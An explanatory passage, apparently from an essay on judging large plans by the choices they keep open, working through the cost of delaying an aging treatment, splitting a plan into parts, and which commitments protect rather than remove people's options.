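In the earlier example, 80,000 people a year died while their country delayed a treatment for aging. By the standard of open choices, these deaths are a terrible loss, because each person who dies loses every choice she would have had afterwards.

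Suppose each year of delay loses 4 units, mostly because of these deaths. A study that is always right would then be worth waiting for if it took less than seven and a half years, since 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5. A study that is right 80% of the time would be worth waiting for only if it took less than three and a half years. Reviewers who want to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and by when.

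They can lose less by separating the parts of the plan. Suppose the treatment is worth 40 whether or not the rest of the plan is good. Since the whole plan was worth either +100 or −60, the rest is worth either +60 or −100, which averages −20. The whole plan therefore looked worth adopting only because it included the treatment.

| Decision | Average worth, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|
| Adopt the whole plan now | 20 |
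| Wait for the truth about the whole plan | 50 |
| Adopt the treatment now and wait for the truth about the rest | 70 |

Delay also does the least harm under the last option, since nobody dies of aging while the reviewers deliberate. The parts of the plan are not fully independent, as the shortage of houses for the young showed, so the real gain would be smaller. But if a committee has to accept or reject everything at once, its caution will do more harm than necessary.

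### Futures that require commitment

Some good things exist only because people give up a choice. A couple who reconsidered their marriage every week would have more options than other couples, but probably a worse marriage. Abolishing slavery removes an option that some people would like to have, and nobody should want it back for the sake of flexibility. Having a child can't be undone, so a society that refused every irreversible step would never have children.

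A commitment can also create choices for someone else. Heitzig and Potham's robot has a reason to label its buttons and commit to doing what each label describes, because a person can then rely on it to get what she wants. Similarly, if the example plan's allocation system could never take a house back, the system would have fewer options, but the family living there could count on staying long enough to plant an orchard.

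Reviewers should therefore ask whose choices a commitment removes and whose it protects. Permanently ending elections would restrict the citizens but not the allocation system. A permanent right to leave the simulated environments, with a home and an income outside, is also a binding commitment, but it would restrict the system to keep the citizens' choices open.
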